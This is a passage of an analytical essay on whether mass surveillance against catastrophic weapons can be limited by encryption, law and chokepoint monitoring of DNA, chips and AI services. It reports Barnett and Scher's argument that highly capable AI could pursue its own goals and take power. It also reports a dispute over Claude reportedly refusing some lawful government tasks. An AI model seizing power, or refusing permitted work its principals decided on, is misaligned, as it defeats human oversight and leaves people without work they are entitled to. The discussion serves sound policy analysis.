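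The possibility of AI-enabled coups raises q. The critic's argument about state incentives both raises q and lowers r, since a government might use its powers badly or develop dangerous weapons itself. The Ye Wenjie effect increases the number of attackers. If that number grew by half and the risk rose in proportion, the system would leave a 3.75 per cent chance of catastrophe instead of 2.5 per cent. The effect would matter far less if the system were nearly perfect. A system that stopped 99 per cent of attacks would still remove 98 per cent of the original risk if the number of attackers doubled.

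How bad permanent tyranny is compared with a catastrophe (v) depends on the kind of catastrophe. People could rebuild after the devastation Bostrom describes, so permanent tyranny would probably be much worse, and v would be well above 1. A value of 0.8 makes more sense if the alternative is extinction, but extinction is much less likely than devastation, so the probability of catastrophe (p) has to be lower. A defender of surveillance can't combine the probability of devastation with the badness of extinction.

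Nobody seems to have estimated q directly. Clare puts the overall chance of stable totalitarianism below 1 per cent. *David Althaus's Shortform* gives Clare's figure for a regime that controls the whole world indefinitely as about 1 in 30,000. If surveillance made that a hundred times more likely, q would be about 0.3 per cent, which is well below break-even in the original example but roughly equal to it in the extinction case. Althaus thinks a totalitarian regime is considerably more likely to control a substantial part of humanity's future. He may disagree with Clare about how much other countries' strong incentive to oppose such a regime would reduce the danger.

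Caplan's figures are much less favourable to surveillance. His estimate of the chance of permanent tyranny would rise from 5 to 25 per cent if the system required a single world government. These figures cover a thousand years, and the chance of catastrophe would also be higher over that period than over a single century. His estimate falls to 0.1 per cent if the number of countries does not decrease, so a surveillance system would be much safer if it left countries independent. However, it would then be harder to make every country take part, which Bostrom thinks would be necessary to control the most dangerous weapons.

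## Can surveillance be limited by design and by law?

The risk that a surveillance system leads to tyranny depends partly on what the watchers can learn and who can stop them. Engineers have proposed systems that could find an attacker while revealing very little about anyone else. Legislatures have tried to control surveillance with courts, oversight boards and expiry dates, which have been in use long enough to judge how well they work.

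### Learning one fact and nothing else

In a 2018 talk, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gave the example of a police dog that sniffs for bombs. Without the dog, an officer who wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb has to open it and see everything else inside. A perfectly accurate dog would reveal only whether there was a bomb. The bag's owner could also see that the officer had used a dog, and hear whether it barked.

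Structured transparency applies the same idea to data. It means arranging technology and rules so that a system reveals only the information needed for an agreed purpose, and only to those entitled to it. Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, explain why this is difficult with ordinary records. Once someone has a copy of a file, its owner can't control what they do with it. Useful facts also come bundled with irrelevant ones, as when a driver shows her whole licence to prove her age. An overseer who checks for misuse usually has to see the data too, and so also needs oversight.

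Trask and colleagues divide the task into five parts:

- Input privacy. Someone can process data without seeing it, as a postman delivers a sealed letter. Homomorphic encryption does this by calculating with scrambled data. In secure multi-party computation, several computers each hold a meaningless piece of the data and work out the answer together.
- Output privacy. Whoever receives the answer can't work backwards to the data. Differential privacy achieves this for statistics by adding random noise, so that removing one person's record hardly changes the chance of any particular result.
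- Input verification. The recipient can check that the data came from a trusted source. Digital signatures can prove this. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could confirm that a person is over 18 without giving her date of birth.
- Output verification. An auditor can check that the computers ran the agreed calculation correctly, again without seeing the data.
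- Flow governance. Nobody can change the purpose of the system alone, for example because several parties hold keys and all of them must agree.

### From three customer lists to one alarm

A weapon might require three materials, each legal and sold by a different company, and the police might want to know who had bought all three in the past 90 days. If 1 per cent of a country's 60 million adults bought each material, and the purchases were unrelated, the three customer lists would name about 1.8 million people, of whom only about 60 had bought all three. Garfinkel describes a similar search for a bank robber, in which police collect tens of thousands of phone records from masts near three banks. A method published in 2014 would give the police only the names that appear in all three sets.

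Secure multi-party computation can do this with simple arithmetic. For each customer, a company writes 1 if she bought its material and 0 if she did not. It then splits that number into three random digits that add up to it, ignoring the tens, and sends one digit to each of three computers. Two companies that sold to her might send 4, 9 and 8 (which add up to 21) and 2, 6 and 3 (which add up to 11). A third company, which did not sell to her, might send 5, 1 and 4 (which add up to 10). The first computer adds its digits, 4, 2 and 5, and drops the ten to get 1. The others get 6 and 5. These three results add up to 12, which becomes 2 after dropping the ten, so she bought two of the three materials, although each computer received only random digits from the companies. A full system would hide even that total and reveal only whether it equalled three.

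A court, a privacy regulator and the police could run one computer each, so the police could not read the lists unless both of the others helped them. If a customer had bought all three materials, the result would go to a duty judge. The judge would see her name and the dates, check whether she had a licence or some other obvious explanation, and only then decide whether to tell the police. The companies would learn nothing, and the police would not find out about anyone who had bought only one or two of the materials. Signatures would show that the records were genuine, and a zero-knowledge proof would show the public that the computers had run the approved search. All three bodies would have to agree before a fourth material could be added. Differential privacy could protect published statistics about the alarms but not the alarms themselves, because it hides whether any particular person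 is in the data.

In reality, people who buy one of the materials are more likely to buy the others. If one in ten buyers of the first also bought the second, and one in ten of those bought the third, there would be 6,000 alarms instead of 60, nearly all of them about people such as farmers and chemists. Encryption would keep their other purchases private but would not make the alarms more accurate. Three plotters could also avoid the search by buying one material each.

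### Can security and privacy both gain?

Garfinkel accepts that privacy and security sometimes conflict, but argues that technology can make the conflict less severe. He believed Estonia had already used secure computation to find tax fraud by comparing companies' accounts without collecting them. Software can also be easier to check than people, because it can keep reliable logs and auditors can measure its error rate. It also lacks the personal motives that led some NSA staff to look up former lovers, a practice common enough to have a name, "LoveInt".

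His examples work because somebody could write down the question in advance, but the freedom tag's software would have to interpret video and recognise weapons that nobody had anticipated. Homomorphic encryption requires heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. If it made processing just a hundred times more expensive, the earlier estimate of $315 a year for one camera would become $31,500. Running the software on the tag itself and sending out only alarms would be much cheaper and would keep ordinary footage off government computers. But the government would still control the software and could update every tag to send everything it records.

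The engineer Eric Drexler, who suggested the name "structured transparency", sketches a broader system in *Security without Dystopia*. An AI inside a secure boundary could follow any clue in the data but report only specific threats. Human investigators could ask only a limited number of narrow questions, and would need substantial evidence to see more. In a country of 60 million, 10,000 questions a year would let them look up at most one person in 6,000, which would rule out mass surveillance by the investigators. But if the software wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of people, it would produce 60,000 suspects, six times as many as they could check. The software would have to become much more accurate before investigators could check every alarm within the same limit.

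Drexler also cites arms control, in which hostile states agreed to reveal some secrets and keep others. He says the United States and the Soviet Union allowed inspections of missile sites, let satellites see into their silos, and permitted surveillance flights with restricted cameras. But the Open Skies Treaty, which governed such flights, dates from 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up. The United States left it in 2020 and Russia in 2021. Either side could respond to cheating by leaving such an agreement, but citizens can't withdraw their data from a government that cheats. Arms control therefore shows that limited disclosure can work between rivals, but it is weaker evidence that limited disclosure would protect individuals from a state.

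### Watching the watchers

Bostrom suggests that several independent bodies should have to approve the system's use. If three bodies each have a 10 per cent chance of approving an improper request, and they decide independently, only one such request in a thousand will get past all three. If one president can dismiss the head of each body, the figure may be closer to one in ten.

His panel of a hundred randomly chosen citizens would not depend on any official. The police would see a clip in full only if at least ten of the panel found it suspicious. If each citizen had a 5 per cent chance of finding an innocent clip suspicious, the panel would pass on about 3 per cent of innocent clips. But if prejudice raised that chance to 15 per cent for people from one religious minority, the panel would pass on about 94 per cent of their innocent clips. The panel is therefore a poor defence against a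 widely shared prejudice, unless the software can hide a person's religion as well as their face.

Another idea is to have an AI monitor review the recordings and give a one-word verdict, then wipe its memory, which can't be done with a human inspector. The monitor then can't reveal what it saw, but its operator could still keep a copy of the recordings or secretly train the monitor to flag dissidents. Wiping its memory could also destroy the evidence that a wrongly accused person needs to challenge the verdict.

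The science fiction writer David Brin argued in *The Transparent Society* (1998) that surveillance will spread despite efforts to limit it, and that citizens should insist on being able to watch the authorities in return, an arrangement often called reciprocal transparency. In 2020, for example, a teenager's video of a Minneapolis police officer killing George Floyd contradicted the police department's first account, and it helped convict the officer because prosecutors and a jury were willing to act on it.

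The security expert Bruce Schneier objected to Brin's proposal in 2008, arguing that equal access to information does not make people equally powerful. A police officer can arrest a citizen based on what he learns, but citizens usually can't do much with what they learn about the police. Public access to the Panopticon would also let neighbours see into each other's homes, and might show everyone how to make the weapon that officers were trying to stop.

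### Rules that a government can change

Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic". Encryption can help ensure that only approved searches run, but people still have to decide which to approve. The three computers in the purchase example could also find everyone who had bought a banned book, donated to an opposition party and telephoned a foreign journalist. A government that copied the system could leave out the regulator's computer, and the government that built it could later change the law and take over the other keys. Bostrom's worry about turnkey totalitarianism therefore applies to a well-designed system too.

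Function creep is the use of data or powers for purposes other than those that justified them. In 2020 Singapore introduced TraceTogether, an app and wearable token that recorded which people had been close to each other. Ministers said that the data would be used only to trace Covid-19 infections. In January 2021 the government told Parliament that the police could also demand the data under the general law on criminal investigations, and that they had already sought it in a murder case. After public criticism, Parliament restricted police use to seven categories of serious crime, but in doing so it formally approved a use that ministers had ruled out.

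A different design would have left the police much less data to demand. Apps built on a system from Apple and Google compared random codes on each user's phone, so the authorities could not decode a list of the people a user had met. This protected users better than a minister's promise, but only if the government chose that design.

### The record of Section 702

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is subject to court oversight, internal audits and an expiry date. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad without individual warrants. The agencies target hundreds of thousands of people a year. The government says that more than 60 per cent of the president's daily intelligence briefing relies on the results, as McDaniel (2026) reports in *A key U.S. spy tool is set to lapse on Friday*. The agencies also collect messages that Americans send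 to these foreigners, and analysts can later search for those messages.

Analysts have misused these searches. A letter from more than two dozen advocacy groups, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Key Democrats Betray Party and US Public, Coalition Says Don't Renew*, lists searches about protesters, members of Congress and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The groups want agencies to get a warrant before reading Americans' messages.

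The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, the secret court that also approved the phone records programme, authorises the collection once a year. In March 2026 it objected to filters that let analysts pull up Americans' messages without the approvals, written reasons or records that the law requires. It still approved another year of collection, according to a WIRED report reposted as Drudge Retort's *US Government Hiding Secret Court Ruling About How It Spies on Americans*. The government's deadline for reviewing the ruling for publication passed on 13 September, and two senators demanded an explanation for the delay. Finding the problem counts in the court's favour, but it let the programme continue and the public could not read its reasons.

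Searches that leave no record also make compliance figures unreliable. The FBI's director told Congress that over 99 per cent of the bureau's searches followed the rules, but Homeland Security News Wire's *Why Is the Government Hiding Court Rebuke on Warrantless FISA Surveillance?* contrasts that claim with the searches that were not logged. In a hypothetical case, 100 violations in 10,000 recorded searches would mean 99 per cent compliance. If there were also 2,000 unrecorded improper searches, the true figure would be 82.5 per cent.

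Congress failed to renew Section 702 before it expired in June 2026. The House had passed an extension to 2029, but the Senate voted 47 to 52 against taking it up. Collection continued because the law allows it until the court's latest approval runs out. Banner and Backbone's *Is a Must-Pass Bill the Only Way to Renew Section 702?*, written in November, gives that date as 17 March 2027. It also reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, testified that the lapse had not substantially reduced the number of messages collected.

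The expiry date has so far given legislators something to bargain with but has not stopped the surveillance. The House bill would add monthly reviews of every FBI search for an American's information, and criminal penalties for knowingly breaking the search rules. Some senators want to attach the renewal to a larger bill that Congress can hardly reject. Reform groups object that this would prevent a separate vote on requiring warrants.

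### A watchdog with one member

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board produced the most damaging official assessment of the phone records programme. The Board is meant to have five members from both parties and needs three to do official business. In January 2025 President Trump removed its Democratic members, leaving one Republican. According to The Record, the Board could then no longer open or close projects, although staff could continue those already approved. Travis LeBlanc, one of the dismissed members, told Hendrix in *Watching the Watchers* that it could not issue official reports or guidance either.

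LeBlanc and another member, Edward Felten, sued. In May 2025 a judge ruled in their favour and, MeriTalk reports, warned that the dismissals would shield counterterrorism work from independent oversight. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, suspended that ruling in July, partly because the law that created the Board does not clearly limit the president's power to dismiss its members. It also held that wrongly protecting officials from the president's control harms the public interest. The court heard the appeal on 17 November 2026. *Privacy Board Dems Say Congress Blocked Firing By Trump* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reports the argument that Congress showed it wanted an independent board when it moved PCLOB out of the president's executive office.

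The Board's position on Section 702 has changed as well. In 2023 its Democratic majority recommended that agencies get court approval before reading Americans' messages (Eric Tucker, Associated Press). In April 2026 the staff published PCLOB's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026), which names a single board member. Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026) quotes Senator Ron Wyden telling people not to "fall for it". A spokesperson replied that in 2024 the full Board had adopted rules for such staff reports.

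Nobody was left on the Board to dissent from the 2026 report, though the report may be right about the programme and the 2023 majority had its own political leanings. The independent bodies in Bostrom's proposal would be vulnerable in the same way if the government they supervised could dismiss their members.

### Taking a power away

Governments sometimes lose surveillance powers. Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the legal basis for the phone records programme, expired in March 2020 when the House and Senate could not agree on how to renew it. Agencies could still use it for investigations that had already begun, but otherwise they had to rely on an older, much narrower law.

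This was an easy case, because the NSA had stopped collecting phone records under the law the year before and the records had helped very little. Section 702 is a harder test because the agencies value it far more. A system that officials credited with preventing the end of civilisation would be harder still to give up, because few politicians would want to test that claim by turning it off.

### When a supplier refuses

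A company that supplies software to a government may object to how it is used. Anthropic supplied the US Department of War with Claude Gov, a version of its AI model for national security work. From autumn 2025 the department insisted that Anthropic allow "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic was willing to drop its other restrictions, but not its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could give the government an unprecedented amount of information about Americans. According to Mondaq's *Anthropic Prevails On Claims In The Northern District Of California*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened in February 2026 to label the company a supply chain risk, and said the department might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the model without restrictions.

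The department then applied the label under two laws, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. In August a California judge, Rita Lin, struck down one of the two designations. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair hearing and exceeded its legal powers. National Law Review's *National Security Is "Not a Blank Check"* (2026) takes its title from her opinion.

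In September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law behind that designation is broader, and the majority read it as covering what a supplier does, whatever its motives. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) explains the department's concern that Claude might refuse a lawful task during an operation, as it had reportedly refused some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to reconsider, and the government opposed the request in November. On 20 November Samuel Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) that the court would probably agree to rehear the case.

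Anthropic's refusal shows that a supplier can slow a government down and force a public argument, but doing so greatly harms the supplier, and the government can still buy from a competitor with fewer objections. Anthropic also can't monitor Claude Gov in use, so it would have had to rely on the department's word or the model's refusals to enforce its ban on mass surveillance.

The department has a reasonable argument too. Voters can't remove the head of an AI company as they can an elected government, and a supplier that can veto surveillance might later veto something the public wants. Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but agrees that privacy should not depend on companies. In *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic*, Guariglia (2026) blames Congress for leaving the question to closed-door contract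 negotiations. The department asked only for lawful uses, so a clear legal ban on mass surveillance would apply whichever company supplied the software.

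## Monitoring laboratories, chips and AI services instead of everyone

A legal ban on mass surveillance would still let a government closely monitor the few things a dangerous project needs. Nuclear inspectors, for example, watch the reactors and enrichment plants that could supply material for a bomb, and don't need to monitor most people. Chokepoint monitoring extends this approach to other scarce inputs, such as synthetic DNA and the chips that run AI.

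Monitoring laboratories, chips and AI services instead of everyone exposes fewer people and makes attackers easier to find. In the earlier example of eight plotters among 8.2 billion people, software that wrongly flagged 0.1 per cent of everyone else produced about a million false alarms for each plotter. If all eight had to buy a material that only 200,000 people order, the same software would wrongly flag 200 customers, or 25 for each plotter. At ten hours per case, one investigator could check them all in about a year.

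These advantages last only while every plotter has to pass through the chokepoint. They disappear if the material becomes common, if people can make it at home, or if a supplier outside the rules will sell it.

For biology, Bostrom says that besides leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies, governments could check the backgrounds of staff in some laboratories and monitor their work, discourage amateur "biohacking" by requiring licences, and limit access to some advanced instruments and information. He regards all of these measures as partial protection, since they can't stop a weapon made from materials that are already everywhere.

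The measures on his list also differ in how many people they would affect. Background checks might cover a few thousand scientists who chose to work with dangerous organisms, while licensing amateur biology would make hobbyists and school clubs ask permission for harmless experiments.

Governments can also make laboratories responsible for monitoring their own work. In July 2026 the White House issued a policy on high-risk biological research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the director of the National Institutes of Health, who wrote that it would hold researchers, institutions and funders accountable for evaluating and reporting such work. This approach puts the burden on people who already fill in safety forms, but it relies on scientists to report projects that they or their employers want to continue.

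### Who is buying DNA?

Many biologists order DNA online by sending a sequence of chemical letters to a supplier, which makes the molecule and posts it to them. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Gammack describes how a responsible supplier screens these orders. The supplier compares each order with sequences linked to pathogens, toxins and other hazards. If there is a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to make the DNA.

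Screening costs money, delays some orders and occasionally means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it may win the sale. Gammack, who works for a supplier, therefore wants Congress to require screening.

The United States has moved slowly in that direction. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to an executive order that made screening a condition of federal research funding. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, published by the US health agency ASPR, set out that condition in April 2024. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework, which left suppliers unsure what the rules would be.

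The White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026, and it takes full effect in October 2027. As NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains, anyone who receives federal money for the life sciences must buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must verify their customers, screen all but the shortest orders, report suspicious ones and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software, which must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole institution.

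The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. These could weaken controls that depend on a few suppliers. New machines will have to refuse any job that an approved screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. However, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by the journal Science, cites the biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall's concern about the many machines already in use. The government encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them, but doesn't require it. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do its part in time.

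The policy's largest gap is that it exempts privately funded companies, laboratories and individuals. A supplier that sells to both publicly and privately funded customers may find it simpler to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A future president could also change the policy without asking Congress.

Legislation could close both gaps. National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026) describes a bill that would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require all gene synthesis providers to screen their orders and customers. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter supporting compulsory screening, as did leaders of American companies that make DNA, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*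 (2026). The DNA companies may be right about the risk, but they also have a commercial interest in making competitors bear the same costs.

Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers in October 2024. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act with binding rules on screening orders and checking customers. The Act needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to follow them. Small companies that sell only in their own countries would not have this reason to screen.

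### How much would screening achieve, and at what cost?

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026) describes what Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that funds this work, hopes to see by 2030. More than 80 per cent of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent would correctly identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the second figure refers to suppliers that screen, about 72 per cent of all suppliers would recognise a dangerous order, and an attacker who chose a supplier at random would have roughly a 28 per cent chance of finding one that would not.

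That would be a great improvement on an honour system, especially since a failed order can lead the police to the attacker. It would still fall far short of the near-perfect interception that Bostrom demands for a weapon that needs only one user. Monrad and colleagues also want enough secrecy that attackers can't tell which suppliers are weak. Such secrecy is sensible, but it makes it harder for journalists and the public to check whether the system works. They acknowledge that recent technical advances have left some current methods inadequate, and that they might one day give screening a lower priority.

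Screening DNA orders has almost no effect on the liberty of most people, who will never place one. A biologist who does will have to let the supplier, and perhaps the FBI, learn what she is working on, which might reveal an unpublished idea or a trade secret. Vaccine researchers are especially likely to have their orders flagged, since they often need parts of dangerous viruses. Because one researcher's mistake can count against a whole university, administrators may also be stricter than the rules require. But screening does not monitor researchers' private conversations, and if a supplier wrongly flags an order, they can usually explain it by phone and provide a grant number.

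Monrad and colleagues plan to extend the monitoring to companies that run experiments for others, automated laboratories, and materials such as live pathogens. They also want better ways to pass signs of misuse to the police. Combining records from several suppliers could reveal a plot that no single supplier would notice. It would also show each scientist's work in detail, so the case for revealing only the final alarm grows stronger as more inputs are monitored, as in the earlier example of three customer lists.

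### Chips and the companies that use them

Developers train the most capable AI models on large numbers of specialised chips. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would occupy about 32,000 chips for three months, if each chip can perform 10¹⁵ calculations a second but achieves 40 per cent of that in practice. Very few organisations own that many chips, and a building housing them is hard to hide because it uses as much electricity as a town.

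Smaller developers can rent chips from cloud companies, so governments have considered making those companies check their customers, as banks do. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule requiring American cloud providers to record foreign customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and to report to the department any foreign customer who trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The identity records would stay with the providers. Americans would lose some anonymity too, because providers would have to check every customer to find out who is foreign.

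Other proposals would monitor where the chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require a way to verify the location of advanced chips that American companies export. One method is to time how long a chip takes to answer a message from a trusted computer. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. This could show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer there, but not what the chip is calculating.

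The location of a rack of chips in a data centre reveals little about anyone's private life. Tracking the chip in a phone or laptop would also track its owner, so a law on chip location should state which chips it covers.

Reporting duties are further advanced. In the European Union, a developer must notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model's training reaches 10²⁵ calculations. The developer must also assess the model's dangers and report serious incidents, unless it shows that the model is less risky than its size suggests. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish their safety plans. Developers of the most computing-intensive models must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, and the state protects employees who disclose serious dangers. A federal duty to report very large training runs lasted from late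 2023 until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that created it.

These rules apply to companies rather than the public, which makes sense if the danger could begin inside a company. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) argue that AI systems much more capable than people could pursue their own goals and take power from humanity. They write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers this the most likely result of building such systems soon. Many AI researchers think it is much less likely. Even someone who accepts the institute's view has no reason to monitor the public, because the useful evidence would be in the developer's test results, its computer logs, and its staff's accounts of problems they have seen.

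Monitoring an AI developer affects the people who work there. A company might check employees' backgrounds and monitor their work computers to prevent the theft of a model. This would burden a few thousand people who chose the job, but it could make them afraid to report their employer. Whistleblower protection therefore matters more where staff are closely watched.

Barnett and Scher want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere if they decide to. Control over specialised chips would be an important part of it. They rate the risk of AI misuse under this plan as low but the risk of a harmful lock-in as medium, about the same as if governments continued to regulate AI lightly. Even these strong supporters of restricting chips therefore see some political danger in their plan.

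Monitoring chips may also become less effective over time. If better methods cut the computing needed for the same result by two-thirds each year, a training run that first needed 32,000 chips would need about 130 after five years and five after eight. To keep preventing such runs, a government would have to monitor universities, then small businesses, and eventually people at home. Monitoring chips is therefore a good way to gain time, but a permanent ban that relied on it could gradually turn into the mass surveillance it was meant to avoid.

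### Reports to the police after Tumbler Ridge

AI companies can also monitor how people use their models. Since May 2025, Anthropic has run software alongside its most capable models to detect and block requests for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI uses automated systems to flag conversations that show signs of planned violence. Human reviewers then read them, and the company may contact the police.

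This practice became publicly controversial after a mass shooting in Canada. In February 2026 an eighteen-year-old killed eight people, most of them at a school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago* (The Independent, 2026) reports that OpenAI had identified and banned the shooter's account in June 2025. The company considered telling the police at the time but did not, because its rule required an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others, and it found no credible or imminent planning.

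Israel National News' *OpenAI employees warned about Canada shooting suspect months ago*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that the shooter had described gun violence to ChatGPT over several days, and that some OpenAI employees urged the company to notify the authorities. OpenAI said that when deciding whether to do so, it also considers privacy and the distress that an unnecessary police visit can cause.

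After the attack, OpenAI promised the Canadian government more flexible criteria for referrals and a direct line to the police. The Decoder's *OpenAI promises Canada tighter safety protocols* cites a vice president's statement that the company would have reported the account under the new rules. This is limited reassurance, because almost any looser rule would have caught a case that reviewers had already found alarming. The merits of the new rules depend on how many harmless people the company would also report.

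Suppose that 50 of a service's users will commit a serious attack this year after writing about it. Suppose also that a strict rule would refer 1,000 people to the police, including 10 of the attackers, while a looser one would refer 20,000, including 30. The looser rule would identify 20 more attackers, but for each of them the police would also receive about 950 extra reports on harmless people. Many people would accept that if a report led to a brief conversation on the doorstep, but far fewer would if officers arrived with guns drawn or the report stayed on a police file for life.

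It is also uncertain whether a report would have prevented the shooting. Police had already visited the shooter's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed firearms. Another warning might have persuaded them to look again, or they might have filed it without acting.

In September the province sued OpenAI for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*). The suit, filed in California, alleges that OpenAI never delivered the reforms it had promised (Tech Times UK, 2026, *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting*). That month a journalist also published some of the shooter's conversations, which the federal government said raised "serious questions" about the company (Vennavally-Rao, 2026, *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI*).

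*OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice* (Kitson, 2026) presents the dispute as a conflict between a duty to report threats and a duty to keep users' secrets. Therapists have faced the same conflict. In 1976 California's highest court ruled that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens somebody must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. But a therapist may have fifty patients and knows them, while an AI company has hundreds of millions of users and knows most of them only through what they type, so it can't easily tell a novelist or a frightened teenager from someone planning violence.

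The comparison suggests a fairly narrow duty, covering threats against identifiable people or places if a human reviewer finds the threats credible. Requiring that the danger also be imminent is harder to defend. In Tumbler Ridge, about eight months passed between the ban and the attack, and if a weapon takes a year to make, a warning given only once the danger is imminent may come too late.

### Has the chokepoint become a crowd?

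Searching AI conversations for weapons work resembles screening DNA orders if the attacker needs the model's help and can't easily get it elsewhere. A gunman doesn't need an AI model, so searching conversations for signs of an ordinary shooting is different. Those conversations give police only evidence of what someone is thinking, and searching them is surveillance of people who happen to write their thoughts where a company can read them.

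DNA suppliers also examine every order without prior suspicion, so the lack of suspicion doesn't distinguish their screening from the monitoring of AI chats. The two differ in how many people are monitored and how much the monitoring reveals. A DNA order shows one purchase by one of a fairly small number of laboratories. By late 2025 ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, a tenth of the world's population, and they ask it about illnesses, debts and failing marriages. When so many people use a service in everyday life, monitoring all their use of it is mass surveillance, even if a private company does the monitoring and most users never hear about it.

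Private monitoring is milder than the freedom tag in some ways. People can stop using a chatbot or choose another one, and a company can't arrest them. But they have less legal protection against searches by a company than against searches by the police. In the United States, the constitutional rule against unreasonable searches applies to the government, not to a company that chooses to search its own service. US law also lets communications companies hand over messages without a warrant if they believe in good faith that somebody is in danger of death or serious injury. If the government required companies to scan every conversation, courts might treat the companies as its agents and demand the usual safeguards. Congress has avoided this problem with child abuse images by requiring companies to report those they find but not to search for them.

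Some people would probably stop confiding in AI models if they expected the police to hear about it, just as fear of surveillance seems to have kept some readers away from Wikipedia articles on terrorism. A man disturbed by violent thoughts might then get no advice, and nobody would have a chance to persuade him to see a doctor.

Companies can reduce these harms by setting a low threshold for refusing help with weapons and a much higher one for contacting the authorities. A student whose question about a virus is wrongly refused loses a few minutes and can ask her teacher, but if the company wrongly sends her name to the police, the consequences may last for years. However, a refusal leaves an attacker free to continue by other means, so Monrad and colleagues consider reports to the police an increasingly important complement to refusals.

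### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how it responds) anyone can download. People can run it on their own equipment, so its developer never sees their conversations and can't report them. Open-weight models weaken the monitoring of AI services much as benchtop machines weaken the monitoring of DNA suppliers.

This privacy is valuable to ordinary users. A doctor can analyse patients' records without sending them to an outside company, and a dissident can ask about her government without leaving a record on a foreign server. But Barnett and Scher warn that openly releasing highly capable models would greatly increase the risk from malicious people, including from biological weapons. They consider such releases likely if current trends continue.

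Monitoring conversations can therefore prevent an attack only if company-hosted models offer dangerous help that downloadable models do not. If that difference disappeared and companies kept scanning the conversations of hundreds of millions of people, they would invade privacy just as much but protect people less, because they would mostly catch those who were careless or had never intended any harm.

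To preserve the chokepoint, a government would have to act before a model's release by requiring the developer to test it for dangerous abilities and withhold it if it failed. This would burden a few companies and restrict what they could publish, but no one would have to read private conversations. Once people have copied a model, no one can recall it, and searching for the copies would mean inspecting personal computers. It would then be better to focus on the physical materials an attacker still needs. Advice from a model doesn't supply laboratory materials, so the more widely people can get that advice, the more prevention depends on the companies that sell DNA.

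## Who would run a worldwide system?

An attacker whom American and European DNA suppliers turn away can try a supplier in a country with no screening rules. Universal surveillance has the same weakness, because one country that doesn't watch its population could shelter the attacker.

### One country without controls

Suppose a surveillance system stops 99 per cent of attackers wherever it operates, and countries with 95 per cent of the world's people adopt it. If attackers stay at home, about 6 per cent of them get through. If half of those in the covered countries first move to a country outside the system, about 53 per cent do. That probably overstates the problem, because police could question people who moved there for no obvious reason, and a small country might lack the laboratories an attacker needs. But even 6 per cent may be too many if one attacker is enough to cause an existential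 catastrophe.

Bostrom calls a country that refuses the necessary safeguards a "delinquent member of the international community". Even if the country is otherwise well governed, he compares it to a failed state that shelters pirates and terrorists. He says other countries would have grounds for complaint, but not what they could do about it.

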